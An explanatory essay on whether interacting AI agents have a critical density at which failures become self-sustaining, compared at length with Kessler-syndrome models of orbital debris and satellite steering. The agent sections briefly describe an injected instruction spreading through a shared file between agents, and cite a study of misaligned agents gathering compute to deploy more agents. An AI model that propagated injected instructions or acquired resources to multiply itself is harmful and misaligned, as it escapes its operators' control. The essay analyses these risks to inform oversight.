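# Is there a critical density of AI agents above which failures sustain themselves, as with debris in orbit?

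## What is being claimed about AI agents and orbital debris?

Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground, contains working and dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of these. A collision between two large objects leaves many fragments, each of which can hit something else. Above a critical number of satellites, collisions can produce fragments faster than the thin upper atmosphere drags them down, and the amount of debris then grows even if nobody launches anything more. *The Kessler Syndrome* (2026), a blog post, traces this idea to a 1978 paper by Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais on the creation of a debris belt.

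One can similarly claim that, past some density of interacting AI agents, failures would keep causing more failures even if nobody deployed new agents and the original cause were gone. The number of agents would then be a hazard in itself, because a company could test every agent, find each one reliable, and still exceed that density by deploying more of them. If the claim is wrong, the number of agents is a poor guide to the danger, and the links between agents matter more.

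### Agents and the links between them

An agent is an AI model given tools and a task, able to act over many steps and read what other agents write. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says agents can send emails, browse the web, execute code and make financial transactions, often with little human oversight. The institute analysed 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

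Agents affect one another in several ways. One agent may send another a message that hands over part of a job. It may also write to a file or shared memory that another agent reads days later, after the first has stopped. Two agents that use the same tool can interfere with each other by overloading it or changing its settings. In a market, agents need not communicate to affect one another, because each one's trades move the prices the others react to.

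Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a system for managing them, since its launch in May 2026. Tens of millions had already appeared in the registry during a two-month preview, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, so the total probably includes many agents that companies already had. Registered agents may also be idle or never exchange anything with each other. The number of agents working on the same task is more relevant to a claim about density. In 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem, which Davenport (2026) cites in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* to show how large these groups have become.

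### Large failures, long chains and self-sustaining cascades

In a cascade, earlier failures cause later ones. Many large failures are not cascades. Suppose 10,000 agents run on the same model, and an update makes them all misread dates. All 10,000 fail, but no agent causes another to fail, and one correction to the model fixes them all. Such faults may become common, because many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out.

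*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes failures as "correlated and connected", a phrase that combines two dangers with different remedies. Running agents on a variety of models makes them less likely to all fail together. Cutting the channels between agents stops one failure from leading to the next. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling fleets of agents inside companies, recommends both remedies. Its main control variable is the expected number of secondary failures per failure.

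Epidemiologists call that quantity the reproduction number, R. Here it is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. The table shows two chains that each begin with 100 failures, one with an R of 0.8 and the other with an R of 1.2.

| Round | New failures, R = 0.8 | New failures, R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 64 | 144 |
| 5 | 33 | 249 |
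| 10 | 11 | 619 |
| Total so far | 457 | 3,215 |

If R is 0.8, 100 initial failures lead to about 500 failures in all before the chain dies out. For any R below one, each initial failure leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) failures, including itself. At an R of 0.98 that total is 50, so 100 initial failures would lead to 5,000. A long and damaging chain therefore doesn't prove that R exceeds one.

A small change can push R above 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security in AI trading systems, estimates R as the number of agents that read each message, post or price, multiplied by the chance that a reader both follows the harmful content and passes it on. If 20 agents read each message and 4% of them pass the harm on, R is 0.8. At 6%, it is 1.2. Real deployments also have repeated contacts and shared causes of failure, so *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*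 (2026) treats R as something to estimate for each deployment rather than take from a model's safety test score.

Even a chain with an R well above one can end by running out of targets. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which 1,000 networked agents could share a post once others had exposed them to it. The researchers varied the fraction of agents that shared the post at the start. In a sparse network, averaging two links per agent, the final number of sharers rose smoothly with that fraction. With an average of five links, the number jumped at a certain starting fraction, so the density of links did produce a threshold. But an agent that had shared the post remained a sharer for the rest of the run, so each could join only once and the spread had to end at 1,000 agents or sooner.

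A cascade is self-sustaining if it continues after its original cause is gone, with nothing new added from outside. This requires failures to keep reaching agents they can affect. For example, an email might trick one agent into writing a harmful instruction into a shared file. A second agent reads the file, fails, and copies the instruction elsewhere. The operator deletes the email and restarts the first agent, which reads one of the copies and fails again. The failures can now continue indefinitely if each causes at least one more on average. The comparison with orbital debris predicts this behaviour, but it is much rarer in the literature than talk of "cascades" would suggest.

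### Who warns of cascades among agents

The fullest warning is the report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. Two of its risk factors bear on cascades. One is network effects, which the report illustrates with a small experiment. GPT-3.5, an early language model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so errors can evidently accumulate without an attacker. However, each version of an article had only one successor, so the errors accumulated along a single chain without branching, and R cannot exceed one in such a chain.

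The other is what the report calls destabilising dynamics. Its main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that the algorithms had contributed to the crash without causing it. Hammond and colleagues add that the arrival of new agents can cause a phase transition, an abrupt change in the behaviour of a whole system. They suggest that regulators might need to limit how many agents interact, perhaps through something like congestion pricing. This is close to the idea of a critical density, but they give no number, and they acknowledge that research on such dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems.

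Runaway behaviour does not show that a high density of agents caused it, because two agents can be enough. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a case on Amazon in which two pricing programs, each responding to the other by a fixed rule, raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

Other warnings concern scale more loosely. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argue that people may be able to contain unexpected behaviour while a few agents do separate tasks, but that this may become much harder once many sets of systems interact. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time will not be enough. Davenport argues that people can keep track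 of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants governments to outlaw large swarms for that reason. This threshold is a limit on human attention, and a group too large for people to follow may still never set off a cascade.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article by another writer in the news archive of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes a fictional disaster set in July 2028. A minor bug disables a major internet provider. Its customers' agents rent servers at other cloud companies, whose own agents mistake the surge for an attack and lock new customers out. Businesses fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts, though every agent in the story does its job. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* distinguishes this kind of spread, in which sound agents amplify a harm, from infection,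 in which each agent that receives harmful content sends it out again. The distinction affects R, which is zero in the 2028 story unless a harmful action by a sound agent counts as a failure.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives more attention to persistence. It describes agents that imitate one another until many act alike, and whole systems that shift into a harmful state and may need a security audit or a regulator to restore them. It classifies what could happen but gives no critical number of agents.

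Nobody appears to have used the orbital debris model to derive a critical density of AI agents, though the comparison does appear as a loose analogy. *The Debris Loop*, for example, is about the software that companies accumulate because AI has made code easy to write, and it compares people who hope to manage that software to people with plans for reclaiming space junk. Even for orbital debris, the term for a self-sustaining cascade of collisions, "Kessler syndrome", is loosely defined. The magazine Aerospace America quotes Kessler's 2010 remark that the term became popular "without ever having a strict definition", and reports that specialists disagree on whether the cascade has begun.

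The most similar serious claim comes from ecology. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) considers misaligned agents that cooperate to obtain computing resources and use them to deploy more agents. Because cooperation is more beneficial in a larger group, there can be a critical population size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. That model describes runaway growth in the number of agents, whereas the orbital claim concerns runaway growth in the number of failures, which could happen even if the number of agents stayed the same.

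### The four premises

Stated as an argument, the claim needs four premises:

1. Failures arise from encounters, and the rate of encounters per member rises with the density of the population.
2. Each failure creates several new hazards.
3. Hazards disappear slowly.
4. Something keeps up the population at risk.

A simple model shows what each contributes. Let *N* agents share one environment. Each failure leaves *m* hazards, such as corrupted files or misleading messages, and each hazard lasts for a time *T*. While it lasts, it causes new failures at a rate *bN*, which is proportional to *N* because a hazard meets more agents where there are more of them. Multiplying these together gives

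R = *m* × *b* × *N* × *T*.

The critical density is the value of *N* above which R exceeds one, which is 1/(*mbT*). To use invented figures, if each failure creates three hazards, each hazard lasts ten hours, and *b* is 0.0001 failures per agent per hour, the threshold is about 333 agents. If operators removed every hazard within one hour, it would rise to about 3,333.

The premises about new hazards and slow removal determine where the threshold lies, but the premise about encounters determines whether there is one. Suppose each hazard reaches the same number of agents regardless of the population's size, for example because each agent exchanges messages with five fixed partners. R then doesn't depend on *N*, so it is the same for 300 agents as for 300,000. The larger population would have more failures in total because more agents can start a chain, but each chain would be no more likely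 to grow.

How long a growing chain of failures can last depends on the population at risk. If failed agents stay out of service, *N* falls with every failure until R drops below one and the chain dies out. Keeping up the number of satellites in orbit takes new launches, but an operator who restarts a failed agent without removing the cause of its failure makes it vulnerable again with almost no effort and no new deployment.

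## Why can debris in orbit grow without new launches?

A collision can break one satellite into hundreds of pieces, so the number of objects in low Earth orbit can grow even when no launch adds mass. Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978), in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites*, compared this process to theories about how the asteroid belt grew. They warned that collisions could begin to form a belt of debris around the Earth before 2000, and that this debris could become more dangerous to spacecraft than natural meteoroids.

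Their argument depends on how fast collisions increase as objects accumulate. In a 2009 essay titled *The Kessler Syndrome*, Kessler compares collisions with explosions of old rocket stages. Doubling the number of stages doubles the number of explosions, but doubling the number of objects quadruples the number of collisions, because each object also meets twice as many others. The 1978 paper used a 1976 catalogue of 3,866 tracked objects, which implied a catastrophic collision, one that breaks an object up completely, about once in 77 years. By 2009 the catalogue had about 13,000 entries, and Kessler put the interval at eight years.

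Four accidental collisions between catalogued objects happened from 1991 to 2009. The 1978 model predicted two, both catastrophic, for roughly the rate of launches and breakups that followed. The collision of the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in February 2009 was the only catastrophic one of the four. Kessler thought this might mean that collisions are more frequent than the model predicted but less often catastrophic, though four collisions are too few to be statistically meaningful.

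Kessler and Cour-Palais expected debris to grow exponentially "even though a zero net input may be maintained". Zero net input still allows launches, as long as they only replace what falls out of orbit. Kessler and Cour-Palais did not claim that orbit had already passed a critical point. That idea came later, when Kessler (1991) set out to calculate the critical density in *Collisional Cascading*.

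### From collision rates to a threshold

In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, Kessler and Anz-Meador (2001) turned this into a critical number of intact objects, meaning whole satellites and rocket stages. Of the fragments, they counted only those heavy enough to break up an intact object.

Suppose a region of volume *U* contains *N* intact objects and *F* dangerous fragments, moving past one another at an average speed *V* of about 7.5 kilometres per second. An intact object breaks up if it hits another intact object or a dangerous fragment. The number of breakups per year is

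*pVN*²/*U* + *qVNF*/*U*,

where *p* and *q* are collision cross-sections, the target areas that determine how close two objects must pass to hit each other. Kessler and Anz-Meador used 53 square metres for two intact objects (*p*) and 14 for an intact object and a fragment (*q*). The first term contains the square of *N* because any intact object can hit any other. The second is proportional to both *N* and *F*.

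Each breakup releases *m* dangerous fragments, which stay in the region for an average time *T*. In equilibrium, the number of fragments present equals the number released per year multiplied by the years each one stays:

*F* = *mT*(*pVN*²/*U* + *qVNF*/*U*).

*F* appears on both sides because fragments make more fragments. Solving for it gives

*F* = *F*₀/(1 − R), with *F*₀ = *mTpVN*²/*U* and R = *m* × (*qV*/*U*) × *N* × *T*.

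*F*₀ is the number of fragments that collisions between intact objects would sustain on their own. R, the reproduction number, is the number of further breakups that the fragments of one breakup cause. It has the same form as the R of the simple agent model, with *qV*/*U* as the rate at which one fragment hits one intact object. Kessler also made the comparison with disease in a letter during the pandemic, *If the COVID-19 models remind you of the Kessler Syndrome, they should*, writing that "the math is the same", with debris in place of the virus.

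As R approaches one, the denominator approaches zero and the equilibrium number of fragments goes to infinity. When R is one or more, there is no equilibrium. The runaway threshold is the value of *N* at which R equals one, *U*/(*mqVT*), so R is the number of intact objects divided by the runaway threshold. *The Critical Density Theory in LEO as Analyzed by EVOLVE 4.0* (Krisko, Opiela and Kessler, 2001) gives the threshold in this form, as a density.

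Kessler and Anz-Meador went one step further and replaced *T* with the physics of drag. A fragment that sinks at a speed *s* takes a time *d*/*s* to pass through a shell of thickness *d*. The volume of that shell is 4π*a*²*d*, where *a* is the distance from the Earth's centre. The thickness cancels, so *T*/*U* becomes 1/(4π*a*²*s*), and the runaway threshold becomes

4π*a*²*s*/(*mqV*).

They divided this by a further 1.1 because the fragments' orbits are slightly oval. The sinking speed *s* is proportional to air density and inversely proportional to the fragment's mass per unit of area, since a heavy, compact piece loses speed more slowly than a light, flat one. A tenfold drop in air density therefore lowers the threshold about tenfold.

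The derivation simplifies by assuming that the density of fragments is the same throughout the region as at its lower edge. It also counts every intact object from the chosen altitude up to the top of the region, because debris from a collision sinks through all the altitudes below it but hardly affects those above.

With 400 intact objects between 900 and 1,000 kilometres, a single dangerous fragment would take roughly 50,000 years on average to hit one. If a breakup releases 90 such fragments, one of them hits an intact object about every 570 years. R therefore exceeds one if fragments stay in the band for longer than about 570 years. According to Kessler and Anz-Meador, most dangerous fragments from this band take a few hundred years to sink into the next crowded region, between 750 and 860 kilometres, which is consistent with their finding that R is close to one in the higher band.

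### Growth below the runaway threshold

The number of fragments can increase even when R is well below one. The equilibrium number of dangerous fragments per intact object is (*p*/*q*) × R/(1 − R). The cross-sections from 2001 give the following values.

| R | Multiplier 1/(1 − R) | Dangerous fragments per intact object in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34 |
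| 0.99 | 100 | 375 |
| 1 or more | none | no equilibrium |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 80% more intact objects. That increase multiplies the total number of fragments by about 16, because the multiplier rises from 2 to 10 and collisions between intact objects more than triple. Most of the harm that higher density can cause therefore comes before the runaway threshold.

At the time of Kessler and Anz-Meador's analysis, there was about one dangerous fragment for every two intact objects below 1,020 kilometres. The table's first row shows that an R of 0.12 is enough to sustain that many fragments. They called the corresponding number of intact objects the unstable threshold, and it equals 14/(14 + 2 × 53), or about 12%, of the runaway threshold. Above the unstable threshold, the number of fragments grows from its level at the time of the analysis, but if R is below one, it eventually levels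 off at a higher equilibrium.

Debris can grow in an unstable region even when fragments cause few further breakups. At an R of 0.12, the fragments of a hundred breakups directly cause only twelve more, and the debris grows because intact objects keep hitting one another. Fragments can sustain the growth by themselves only above the runaway threshold, which is about eight times the threshold for instability. A description of low Earth orbit as "past the critical density" could refer to either threshold.

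The unstable threshold also depends on how much debris is already there. A large explosion would raise it, since the new fragments might exceed what the intact objects can sustain. A 2010 paper by Kessler, Nicholas Johnson, J.-C. Liou and Mark Matney, also titled *The Kessler Syndrome*, concludes from this that an explosion or a weapons test brings the region to its equilibrium sooner but does not "trigger" instability, because the equilibrium depends on the intact objects. In an unstable region, removing a cloud of fragments would only delay the growth of debris.

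### Measuring a breakup

Estimates of *m*, the number of dangerous fragments per breakup, come mostly from deliberately destroyed satellites. In September 1985 the US Air Force hit P-78, an 850-kilogram satellite at an altitude of 525 kilometres, with a projectile of about 16 kilograms. Earlier tests had shown that at 10 kilometres per second an object can break up a satellite up to 1,250 times its mass, so a fragment had to weigh at least 0.68 kilograms to break up a satellite as heavy as P-78. Kessler and Anz-Meador counted 68 such fragments and estimated 80 to 95 after allowing for pieces radar had missed. A laboratory test on a much smaller satellite gave 90 to 100, and they chose 90 as their value for *m*.

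The same test showed how well drag clears debris at low altitude. Of 234 P-78 fragments with traceable orbits, only eight were still in orbit in January 1998. By contrast, a dangerous fragment would take about 8,000 years to sink from around 1,400 kilometres to 1,000.

Lewis and Kessler's new assessment (2025), also titled *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, had data on six breakups. The number of dangerous fragments ranged from 25 for Iridium 33 to 145 for DebriSat, a modern satellite design that a US consortium destroyed in a laboratory. They adopted 112 as the median, which is correct only if Iridium 33 is left out. They considered it an outlier because some of its mass may not have been involved in the collision. The median of all six is about 104, and using it would change the threshold by only about 8%.

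The gap is larger for rocket stages, because nobody has published fragment data from a high-speed collision with one. Explosions of rocket stages produce fewer dangerous fragments than P-78 did, and those fragments fall sooner. If collisions with stages do the same, satellites contribute nearly ten times as much to the instability as stages. In 2001, Kessler and Anz-Meador found that no altitude below 1,020 kilometres exceeded the runaway threshold when they ignored rocket stages altogether.

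Krisko and colleagues checked the thresholds with EVOLVE 4.0, a NASA simulation that draws each collision at random and tracks fragments as they move between altitudes. They averaged ten runs of 1,000 years and allowed no explosions. Debris growth ran away when they held the number of intact objects at its level from around 2001, but not when they held it at three quarters of that level. This supports the idea of a threshold, but when they put the simulation's values into the simple formula, it predicted instability without runaway growth. The two methods agree within an order of magnitude, so a region slightly above or below the calculated threshold could be on either side of the real one.

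They also found that growth depends on the size of the objects as well as their number. In a run where rocket stages left orbit soon after use, debris grew much more slowly with 3,500 intact objects than it had with 2,915 when the stages stayed in orbit. The stages are large, and larger targets lower the threshold.

### Where orbit stood in March 2025

In February 1999, just over 1,000 intact objects orbited below 1,020 kilometres, and the runaway region extended from 800 to 970 kilometres. Lewis and Kessler counted more than 12,000 in March 2025, many of them belonging to a single operator. They found that the population met or exceeded the runaway threshold at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 kilometres, and was well above it beyond 620 kilometres. The unstable region began at about 420 kilometres.

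The runaway threshold itself had moved little. Lewis and Kessler used more fragments per breakup and larger satellites than the 2001 study, but fragments with less mass for their area. Leaving aside a change of atmospheric model, these values together lower the threshold by about a quarter. Rocket stages no longer affect the result much, because the average satellite below 1,020 kilometres is now larger than the average stage. The result is more robust than the 2001 one for that reason, and because most altitudes are well above the threshold. Lewis and Kessler left out satellites' ability to steer away from collisions because they considered it too uncertain to include.

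### Constant numbers and no launches

These thresholds come from a model that holds the number of intact objects constant, so a new launch must replace each one that a collision destroys or drag brings down. They therefore do not show that debris would run away if launches stopped. Kessler stated this assumption in 1991. A literal runaway to an infinite number of fragments would require an infinite supply of replacements, as explained in the 2010 paper.

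Liou and Johnson tested the stronger claim in *Earth Satellite Population Instability* (2006), using LEGEND, a three-dimensional NASA simulation. They assumed no launches after December 2004 and no disposal of existing satellites. Over 50 runs of 200 years each, the total number of objects larger than 10 centimetres stayed about level until 2055, as new collision fragments replaced debris that fell, and then rose. The runs averaged about 18 collisions, 11 of them catastrophic. Between 900 and 1,000 kilometres, where about 60% of the catastrophic collisions occurred, the number of objects more than tripled and the chance of a collision rose tenfold, roughly as the square rule predicts.

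So debris can grow for at least two centuries without new launches, but not forever, because every catastrophic collision destroys intact objects and R falls with their number. A fragment needs at least 1/1,250 of a satellite's mass to break it up, so a satellite could produce at most 1,250 fragments capable of destroying another like it, and in practice produces about a hundred. The 2010 paper puts the number of intact objects between 900 and 1,000 kilometres at about 500 and the runaway threshold at about 400. Without launches, drag and collisions would eventually bring the number below 400 and R below one.

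But "eventually" is a long time at that altitude. The simulation implies six or seven catastrophic collisions in the band over 200 years, which would destroy at most about 13 of the 500 intact objects. The rest would stay in orbit, mostly because the air is so thin. So for the next few centuries, keeping the population constant would have much the same result there as ending launches completely. Kessler added in 1991 that if fragmentation were left to reduce the number of large objects, orbit would probably be too dangerous to use by the time the growth stopped.

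In the lowest orbits that large constellations use, drag brings down an abandoned satellite and its fragments within months or a few years. Lewis and Kessler think runaway growth in debris is possible even there, because operators plan to keep replacing satellites for decades. That growth would depend on the replacements, and if they stopped, drag would clear most of the region within years. Whether debris can grow without new launches therefore depends on altitude, and the answer is clearest at 900 to 1,000 kilometres.

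### How fast would it happen?

Kessler and Anz-Meador complained that some readers took a density above the runaway threshold to mean an immediate exponential increase in debris. Their calculation for 900 to 1,000 kilometres began slightly above that threshold, with 400 intact objects and 200 dangerous fragments, and the fragments took about 100 years to double. When they left out rocket stages, the band fell below the threshold, and the fragments took a few thousand years to level off at about twice their initial number.

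Most of that first doubling comes from collisions between intact objects rather than from a cascade. With those starting numbers, such collisions cause about 7.6 times as many breakups as fragments do, by the ratio (53 × 400)/(14 × 200). Fragments become the larger cause only once there are about 1,500 of them. In Krisko and colleagues' run with early disposal of rocket stages, collisions between intact objects also dominated for about the first 500 years. A region above the runaway threshold would therefore look much like one below it for a long time.

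That makes it hard to tell whether a cascade has started. Matney, a NASA debris scientist, told Aerospace America that the problem was not acute yet and that the chance of another major collision was about one in ten each year. Kessler wrote in 2009 that the term Kessler syndrome was never meant to describe a cascade over days or months. In the Japanese animated series Planetes, a cascade produces billions of pieces in a very short time and cuts the Earth off from space.

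Growth could speed up, however. Kessler and Anz-Meador estimated that doubling the number of intact objects could make the number of fragments grow about ten times faster. In the 2009 essay, Kessler also warned that very large constellations or anti-satellite warfare could let one failure lead to many others in much less than a year. The threshold determines whether growth has a limit, while the rate of growth depends on how far the population is above the threshold and how often its members meet.

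Finkleman, in *Space Debris as an Epidemic*, uses epidemiology to argue that there is no tipping point, and that fragments will increase under all circumstances until they reach a new and more hazardous equilibrium. The finite mass in orbit is a good reason to expect the growth to end, but that doesn't rule out a threshold. An epidemic in a finite population also ends, and whether R exceeds one still determines whether a small outbreak can become a large one.

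### Chance near the threshold

The equations so far describe averages. Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity*, treat each launch, collision and re-entry as a random event. This changes little when R is far from one, because fragments still die away if R is below one and multiply out of control if it is above. When R is close to one, the average trend is weak, so chance can determine whether the number of fragments grows or shrinks. A few extra collisions leave more fragments, which make larger random swings possible.

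If R is exactly one, the average number of fragments stays constant, but individual histories differ widely. The number of fragments has a one in ten chance of reaching ten times its initial value, and a one in a hundred chance of reaching a hundred times that value. The fragments eventually die out, though this may take extremely long. If R is slightly above one, the number of fragments runs away with probability 1 − e^(−(R − 1)*F*), where *F* is the initial number, and otherwise the fragments die out. Near the threshold, chance alone can therefore start a runaway or prevent one that would be certain if calculated from averages. Meanwhile, the number of satellites may look steady, because it changes much faster than the number of fragments and settles around its own average.

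When there are many fragments, luck matters only in a tiny range of R. With 500,000 fragments, the formula gives a 39% chance of a runaway if R is one millionth above one, and more than 99% if R is ten millionths above one. Nobody knows the real R nearly that precisely, so for a large population of fragments, uncertainty about the threshold matters far more than luck.

Behera and colleagues also assume that a satellite hit by a fragment yields only one new fragment. Real breakups release about a hundred dangerous ones, so chance probably matters over a wider range than they calculate. Their equations omit collisions between intact objects because these are so rare, yet in the 2001 calculation such collisions were the main source of new fragments at first. As long as satellites remain in orbit, these collisions can restart the process even after every fragment has gone.

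## How far do avoidance manoeuvres and disposal move the orbital threshold?

The orbital thresholds are numbers of intact objects, and many of these are working satellites, which can dodge other objects and leave orbit at the end of their lives. This partly answers an obvious objection to comparing AI agents with orbital debris, which is that operators can stop or restrict an agent but nobody can steer a fragment. However, the calculations from 2001 and 2025 treated all the intact objects as uncontrolled.

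Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, has more than 10,000 satellites that steer themselves. According to Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky*, each one recalculates its position every ten minutes, predicts its path for the next 48 hours and compares that path with a US military database of other objects. If a collision looks possible, the satellite fires its thrusters until the chance is below one in 30 million. The usual industry standard is one in 10,000. Starlink satellites made about 300,000 of these manoeuvres in 2025, an average of 40 each.

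### Adding control to the model

Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, judges that Lewis and Kessler's 2025 thresholds were probably too pessimistic because their model left out steering. The paper adds steering, failures and disposal to that model. The new version treats each constellation as if it were alone in a debris-free orbit, and gives a runaway threshold and a lower, unstable threshold for each one.

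Suppose that a share ε of manoeuvres succeeds, and that a success leaves a fraction α of the original collision rate. Working satellites then collide at

εα + 1 − ε

times the rate they would without steering. Lewis sets α at 0.01. The factor is therefore 0.01 if every manoeuvre succeeds, about 0.02 if 99% do and about 0.11 if 90% do. A failure rate of only 1% doubles the number of collisions, because the few failures then cause as many as all the successes together.

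This factor governs only part of the threshold, because it applies only to satellites under control. Dead satellites cannot dodge anything, so the formula counts them separately and at full weight. Lewis assumes that satellites work for five years and that 1% of them fail, so each year a constellation leaves behind two dead satellites for every 1,000 working ones. If a dead satellite takes five years to sink through the constellation's altitude band, the band will contain ten of them at any time for every 1,000 working satellites. With perfect steering, those ten are as likely to be hit as the 1,000 working satellites combined.

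The table shows the factor by which control raises the runaway threshold in this formula. A value of 100 means that an operator could maintain 100 times as many satellites as without steering. The values are calculated from the formula and are not results that Lewis reports. They leave out the small effect of satellites on their way up or down.

| Manoeuvres that succeed | Collision factor for working satellites | Threshold multiplier, no dead satellites | Threshold multiplier, dead satellites take 50 years to sink through the band |
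|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 100 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 50 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 5 |

Without dead satellites, improving the success rate from 90% to 100% raises the threshold elevenfold. If dead satellites linger for 50 years, the same improvement does not quite double it. Above about 500 kilometres, drag lowers a satellite orders of magnitude more slowly than its own engine would, so Lewis concludes that the share of satellites that fail largely determines how many objects accumulate there. (The printed formula also divides the term for dead satellites by the area of the orbital sphere. This appears to be a misprint, because the area cancels in the derivation.)

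The method of disposal matters too. An operator can fly an old satellite down under control until it enters the atmosphere, so that it can keep avoiding collisions on the way. Or it can move the satellite to an orbit from which it will fall within five years, as the US Federal Communications Commission requires, and then shut it down, after which the satellite can no longer steer. For a constellation at 550 kilometres with perfect steering and no failures, the formula gives a multiplier of 100 with controlled descent but only about 30 with the five-year method.

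### Which constellations exceed a threshold?

Lewis applied the model to 16 constellations that companies have deployed or plan to deploy. With adjusted assumptions about their satellites, nine exceeded a critical size. Six, including the Chinese constellation Guowang and SpaceX's planned million orbital data centres, exceeded the runaway threshold. The other three exceeded only the unstable threshold.

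The count of nine depends partly on the adjustments. Starcloud, a plan for about 88,000 satellites, exceeds the runaway threshold if its satellites have at least twice the mass and area of the first one. Telesat Lightspeed, a plan for 300, drops below both thresholds if its satellites last eight years instead of five, because fewer replacements mean fewer failures each year. The million data centres are so far above the runaway threshold that no plausible change in satellite size alters the result.

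A larger constellation is not necessarily closer to its threshold. Eutelsat Next, with 528 fairly small satellites, exceeds its unstable threshold, while a Starlink service for mobile phones, with 15,000 much larger satellites, stays below both thresholds. Altitude is probably the main reason, since Starlink flies low, where drag quickly clears fragments and dead satellites. For one constellation planned at 1,800 kilometres, both thresholds are below eight satellites, even though Lewis assumes perfect steering. The constellation's operator intends to put at least 300 satellites in each orbital plane.

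E-Space's planned constellation of about 454,000 ten-kilogram satellites is the clearest evidence that control matters. If the satellites can steer, the constellation stays below both thresholds. Without propulsion, it exceeds the runaway threshold everywhere above 360 kilometres, and the operator could maintain fewer than 100 satellites at the highest planned altitude.

The number of satellites matters for a given design at a given altitude, although Miles Lifson, an expert on orbital capacity at the Aerospace Corporation, told Scientific American that it is "a really ill-posed way to think about" the limit in general. Eutelsat Next and its sister constellation OneWeb together exceed the runaway threshold unless their satellites last eight years. Neither exceeds it alone, so a regulator who assessed each constellation separately would miss the problem.

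### How well does steering work?

Lewis's model optimistically assumes that every manoeuvre succeeds, warnings arrive in time, and each constellation has the whole orbital shell to itself. It also leaves out explosions and fragments that are usually too light to break up a satellite, though some of these could still do so. More realistic assumptions would lower the thresholds, so the constellations that already exceed them would still do so, and some that are now below them might exceed them too.

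Avoidance manoeuvres depend on knowing where satellites are. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found errors of up to 40 kilometres in a satellite's estimated position immediately after a manoeuvre. A satellite that dodges one object can therefore become harder for others to avoid. Communication can also fail. In 2019, a European Space Agency satellite had to dodge a Starlink satellite because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had kept Starlink's operators from seeing that the risk was rising.

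Satellites can dodge only tracked objects, and ground radar usually detects only objects of at least ten centimetres. Avoidance manoeuvres also cannot prevent collisions between two dead objects. Darren McKnight of the tracking company LeoLabs estimates a 29% chance of a collision in 2026 at around 975 kilometres, where many old rocket stages orbit. Fragments from such a collision would sink through the altitudes where working satellites fly.

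The number of avoidance manoeuvres also grows faster than the number of satellites. Lewis estimates that a million data-centre satellites would need a billion manoeuvres a year, or 1,000 each, which is 25 times the average for Starlink in 2025. A modelling study described in MIT AeroAstro's *ARCLab for Space.com* found that the share of satellites needing more than ten manoeuvres a month rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 1.4% in early 2025. The researchers chose ten as the point at which operating a satellite might become too complicated to be worthwhile.

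If avoidance systems have limited capacity, more debris makes them less effective. In *Averting 'Gravity'*, Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) model each satellite with a queue of close approaches, each of which it must deal with by a deadline. As fragments multiply, the satellite misses a larger share of the deadlines and is more likely to break up, which adds fragments. The same launch rate can then lead to either of two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot, depending on the orbit's history.

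In one of Gopalan and Honnappa's examples, debris jumps to the high level once launches exceed 2.51 per unit of time. Launches must then fall by 26% before the debris clears. If the failure rate of manoeuvres in a nearly clean orbit drops from 5% to 0.5%, the orbit can support 3.19 launches per unit of time before the jump, but launches must then fall by 39% for the orbit to recover. So more reliable manoeuvres allow more satellites but make a collapse harder to reverse. The amount of debris remains finite at every launch rate in this model, partly because Gopalan and Honnappa assume that working satellites always avoid one another and dead satellites.

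Limited avoidance capacity changes the simpler model's conclusion that an explosion cannot trigger instability. A large enough cloud of fragments could require more manoeuvres than satellites can make, pushing an orbit from the low-debris state into the high-debris one. The orbit would then stay there even after the original fragments had fallen.

### What would happen if all steering stopped?

Thiele and colleagues propose the CRASH Clock as a measure of how much safety in orbit depends on steering. It estimates the average time until two tracked objects could collide if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. They calculate it from the density of objects at each altitude and the objects' relative speeds and assumed sizes.

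The published values are easy to misread because the team changed the calculation. The paper's first version, from December 2025, gave 2.8 days for June 2025. The revised version gives 5.5 days for the same date because it counts each pair of similar objects once instead of twice. The correction has a smaller effect on the value for 2018, when most dangerous pairs were a satellite and a piece of debris. The table also includes dates from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* web page, which uses the revised calculation.

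| Date of the satellite catalogue | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | 121 days | 164 days |
| 25 June 2025 | 2.8 days | 5.5 days |
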